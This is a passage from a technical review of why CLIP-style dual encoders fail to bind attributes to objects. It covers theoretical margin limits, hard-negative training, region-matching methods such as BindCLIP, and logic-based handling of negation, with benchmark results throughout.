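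They also conclude that retraining CLIP or re-projecting its embeddings cannot help. The results from the probes and the linear correction are evidence against this for trained models, since pictures with swapped attributes clearly have different embeddings and re-projection did help.

### Conditions that can be met

In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) replied in August with a reformulated list of requirements. Present objects must still score above absent ones, and each image's own caption must also score above the caption of any other scene by some fixed margin. Lo shows that embeddings with $N$ dimensions can satisfy both requirements for scenes of up to $N/2$ objects, or 256 objects for a CLIP model with 512 dimensions.

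The construction places the objects' text embeddings on a curve where, for any small enough set of objects, some direction scores every object in the set above every object outside it. Many directions do this for the same set, so scenes with the same objects but different attributes can each get a different direction. Each image and its caption share one of these directions as their embedding, so their similarity is 1 and every other caption scores lower. This proves that a solution exists, but the margin could be tiny.

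A second construction, which gives definite margins, assigns every word a random vector of +1s and −1s. Adding the vectors for "red", "car", "blue" and "dog" gives the same total for both captions, which is the bag-of-words failure. The construction instead multiplies "red" by "car" entry by entry, does the same for "blue" and "dog", and adds the two products, so swapping the colours changes the products. In simulations with 4,096 dimensions, the margins for scenes of two, four and eight objects were 1.00, 0.50 and 0.25, close to the predicted $2/k$ for $k$ objects. These products are not similar to the vector for "car" alone, so this code can't rank the objects in a scene. Adding each object's own vector to its product makes ranking possible but halves the margin.

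Lo leaves out the requirement that pictures of one object with different attributes stay close together, and lists as an open problem whether this requirement conflicts with the ranking of objects. The reformulated list also doesn't cover spatial relations or negation. It therefore remains unproven whether the full set of conditions from Kang and colleagues can be satisfied.

### Three limits under added assumptions

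Lo argues that because binding is possible in general, any proof of a limit on binding needs a further assumption. The paper proves three such limits, which concern nested phrases, the contrastive loss and paraphrases.

**Nested phrases.** Suppose a code combines $b$ parts into a phrase by multiplying each part's vector by a vector for its role and adding the results, then combines $b$ phrases in the same way, and so on for $D$ levels. Each level dilutes a change in one part by a factor of $b$, because the part contributes only one of $b$ terms. If the vectors don't interfere with each other, swapping two words at the lowest level leaves a margin of

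$$2b^{-D}$$

at the top. With two parts per phrase and three levels, the margin is 2/8, or 1/4.

In a finite number of dimensions, random overlaps between vectors create noise. Lo uses $10/\sqrt N$ as the smallest reliably detectable margin, which is 0.44 for 512 dimensions. Two levels of nesting, with a margin of 0.5, meet this threshold, but three do not. A more lenient threshold would allow about four levels.

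The finite-dimensional theorem depends on one unproved step, that each combined vector stays evenly spread over its coordinates with high probability. Lo proves this only on average, though simulations with up to 65,536 dimensions agree with the formula. The formula may not describe CLIP, because it applies only to codes built in this way, and Lo has not yet measured how real text encoders handle nested captions.

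**The reward for binding.** The ideal score from the section on the training objective does distinguish a caption from its swap, so a perfect model would bind. Lo calculates how much a model loses by not doing so. Take any scoring model and replace each caption's score with the average over all captions that use the same words. This removes binding and raises the loss by at most

$$(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

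Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the chance that a random wrong caption uses the same words as the right one. The factor $\log 2$, about 0.69, is the loss from a tie between two captions. The last term is small if the model easily rejects captions with different words. $\Delta$ is the model's smallest lead in score over those captions, and $R$ is the largest difference in score among captions with the same words.

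If one wrong caption in 10,000 is a swap and the other terms are negligible, binding reduces the loss by at most 0.00007. Even binding attributes exactly backwards increases the loss only slightly, by about $\pi$ times the average margin. The objective therefore does little to encourage binding when object names alone usually identify the right caption.

The theorem covers a loss with one wrong caption at a time, whereas CLIP compares each image with 32,767. If one random caption in ten million were a swap, about one image in 300 would have a swap in its batch, so the incentive in CLIP's training is probably somewhat larger than the formula implies. A weak incentive is also not the only obstacle. In a companion study that Lo cites, changing the wrong captions from no swaps to all swaps improved swap accuracy on COCO only from 62% to 70%.

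**Paraphrases.** A useful text encoder should give "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue dog and a red car" similar embeddings, but keep "a blue car and a red dog" apart, although all three contain the same words. To measure the conflict, Lo uses a neutral text that lists the words without pairing them, such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". If the correct and swapped captions both have a cosine similarity of at least $1-\delta$ with it, each lies within a distance of $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of it. They are then at most twice that far apart, and no image vector of length one can produce a margin larger than that distance:

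$$M\le\lVert y-y'\rVert\le 2\sqrt{2\delta}$$

For $\delta=0.02$, the margin can't exceed 0.4.

Lo measured these quantities for the text encoders of 18 models, using 675 combinations of objects and colours. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the correct and swapped captions were 0.29 apart on average, while the ceiling was 1.13. Across all the models, the distance was between 25% and 35% of the ceiling. CLIP already gives a confident answer with a lead of 0.05, so the existing distance of 0.29 would be more than enough if the image vectors differed along the same direction, which agrees with the probes.

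The distance between two captions helps explain which tests are hard. On SugarCrepe, 14 models did worst on object swaps, where the captions were closest together (0.27 apart, 65% accuracy), and best when a caption named a wrong object (0.49 apart, 93% accuracy). Across five categories, the correlation between distance and accuracy was 0.99. But that figure is based on only five points, and the correlation across models was only 0.07. Two fine-tuned models, both called DAC, scored 85.0% and 86.8% on SugarCrepe, compared with 77.5% for the original CLIP, though they hardly moved the captions apart.

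### Training on swapped captions

The loss analysis suggests adding swapped captions to the training batches as a remedy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO to produce NegCLIP. It scored 71% on ARO's attribute swaps, 81% on its relation swaps and 75% on SugarCrepe's swaps. These scores are about the same as those of the linear correction, which trains far fewer parameters.

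These gains don't carry over to unfamiliar pictures. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues introduced BISCOR-CTRL, a test made from CLEVR scenes, in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (April 2026). Each item has two pictures and two captions, with the colour, size, material or number of the objects swapped between them. A model succeeds on an item only if it picks the right caption for both pictures and the right picture for both captions. CLIP succeeded on 1.4% of items and NegCLIP on 1.8%. Full fine-tuning on COCO with generated hard negatives gave 1.9%.

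Random scoring would get one item in six right (16.7%), because both correct pairs must outscore both wrong ones. CLIP does much worse because its similarity scores barely change with the swap, so the same caption usually scores higher for both pictures.

### Matching parts of the caption to parts of the picture

A bag of words is harmless if the picture contains only one object. Miranda and colleagues exploit this without any training:

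1. Cut the picture into many overlapping crops.
2. Split the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the whole caption as well.
3. Embed every crop and every phrase with the frozen encoders.
4. Find the most similar crop for each phrase and average these similarities.

For "white cat", the best crop would have to show a white cat, and a white dog elsewhere in the picture no longer helps. The table gives the percentage of BISCOR-CTRL items solved.

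| Model and scoring | All | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, whole picture | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| CLIP, parts matched | 24.9 | 76.5 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant), whole picture | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant), parts matched | 56.4 | 96.2 | 18.1 | 91.7 | 19.7 |

Matching parts nearly solves colour and, for the larger model, material. Results for size and quantity remain close to or below the 16.7% that random scores would achieve, probably because enlarging a crop hides the object's original size and one crop seldom contains everything to be counted.

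To avoid splitting captions by rule, Miranda and colleagues also trained a small transformer that reads all of CLIP's patch and token vectors together. Trained on COCO, it raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 63.3% to 76.3%. It solved 15.1% of BISCOR-CTRL, which is a large improvement on CLIP but no better than random scores. The same transformer solved only 1.2% when given only the two final embeddings. Those embeddings must contain some information about which attribute belongs to which object, since the linear correction worked well when trained on CLEVR scenes. But a correction learned from photographs doesn't seem to transfer to rendered scenes.

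Kang and colleagues earlier proposed a similar remedy. They compute the similarity between every text token and every image patch, arrange the results in a table, and train a small convolutional network to score it. Words such as "left of", which don't correspond to any patch, get fixed random rows in place of their similarities. The version trained on COCO raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy on ARO's attribute swaps from 61.8% to 68.1%, and on What'sUp, a test of spatial relations, from 30.5% to 63.7%. On a CLEVR test with a chance level of 25%, accuracy rose from 20.2% to 39.9%.

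The similarity maps are much worse than a standard CLIP model at ordinary search. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the maps ranked the right COCO photograph in the top five only 34.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the CLIP model.

### Forcing words to compete for regions

Matching each phrase to its best region independently can assign two phrases to the same region. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with optimal transport, a method for distributing fixed amounts of weight between two sets so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Each token in the two candidate captions has limited weight to assign, and each image patch can receive only limited weight, so matching a patch to one word leaves less of its capacity for the others. Tokens and patches without a counterpart can be matched to an empty slot. The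 caption whose words better fit their assigned regions gets a bonus added to its CLIP similarity.

The gains, published in September 2026, are small. ARO accuracy rose from 57.69% to 60.33%, with gains of 3.4 points on relations and 1.8 on attributes. SugarCrepe accuracy rose from 78.38% to 79.23%, and accuracy on its attribute swaps rose from 62.3% to 65.5%. The 95% confidence intervals for both SugarCrepe gains include zero.

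To test whether the assignment of tokens to patches matters, Song and colleagues kept the total weight of every token and patch but removed the information about which token went with which patch. Accuracy fell by 0.97 points on ARO's relations and rose by 0.88 points on its attributes. The assignment therefore helps with spatial arrangement, but something else must account for the gain on attributes.

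The method compares two captions at a time, so it can't produce an embedding to store in a search index. Similarity maps and part matching need many vectors per picture and more computation for each comparison, while hard-negative training and the linear correction keep one vector per picture.

### Negation, rewording and logic outside the encoder

Treating a text as a collection of concepts also explains why these models fail at negation, since "no umbrella" still mentions an umbrella. When Alshehri and colleagues tested queries on COCO made of "no" plus an object's name, an image without the object outranked an image with it only 11.2% of the time.

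Trivial rewording of a query lowered the rank correlation between CLIP's image rankings to 0.95, although the ranking should stay the same when the meaning does. Replacing "and" with "or", which does change the meaning, lowered it to 0.94. CLIP's rankings therefore change about as much when a query is merely reworded as when its logic changes.

Alshehri and colleagues published a remedy in July 2026 that applies the logic outside the encoder. A language model splits the query into concepts and marks the ones that must be absent. CLIP scores each concept separately, and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability $p$, which is replaced by $1-p$ if the concept must be absent. For concepts joined by "and", the method takes the harmonic mean of these values, which is low if any of them is low.

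Suppose the query is "an umbrella and no person" (the probabilities here are invented). The first picture has an umbrella with probability 0.9 and a person with probability 0.8. For the second picture, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. CLIP roughly averages the two concepts, which gives 0.85 for the first picture and 0.45 for the second, so the picture with the person ranks higher. Applying the logic replaces the probability of a person with the probability of no person, which is 0.2 for the first picture and 0.9 for the second. The harmonic mean of the umbrella and no-person probabilities is 0.33 for the first picture and 0.85 for the second, so the correct picture ranks higher. The method uses the difference between the logical and plain averages to correct CLIP's original score, so scores for queries without logical words don't change.

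On FACTOR-Bench, where a model chooses between two captions that differ in their logic, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5%. The best model fine-tuned for negation or composition reached 73.2%. Ordinary retrieval on COCO fell only from 55.3% to 55.2%. The benchmark supplies the correct split of each query, but using splits from a language model instead lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

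The method depends on CLIP scoring each concept reliably, and Alshehri and colleagues leave attribute binding to future work. Splitting "a red car and a blue dog" into "a red car" and "a blue dog" would not be enough, because a picture of a blue car and a red dog also contains a car and something red. Each phrase would still have to be matched to the right part of the picture.
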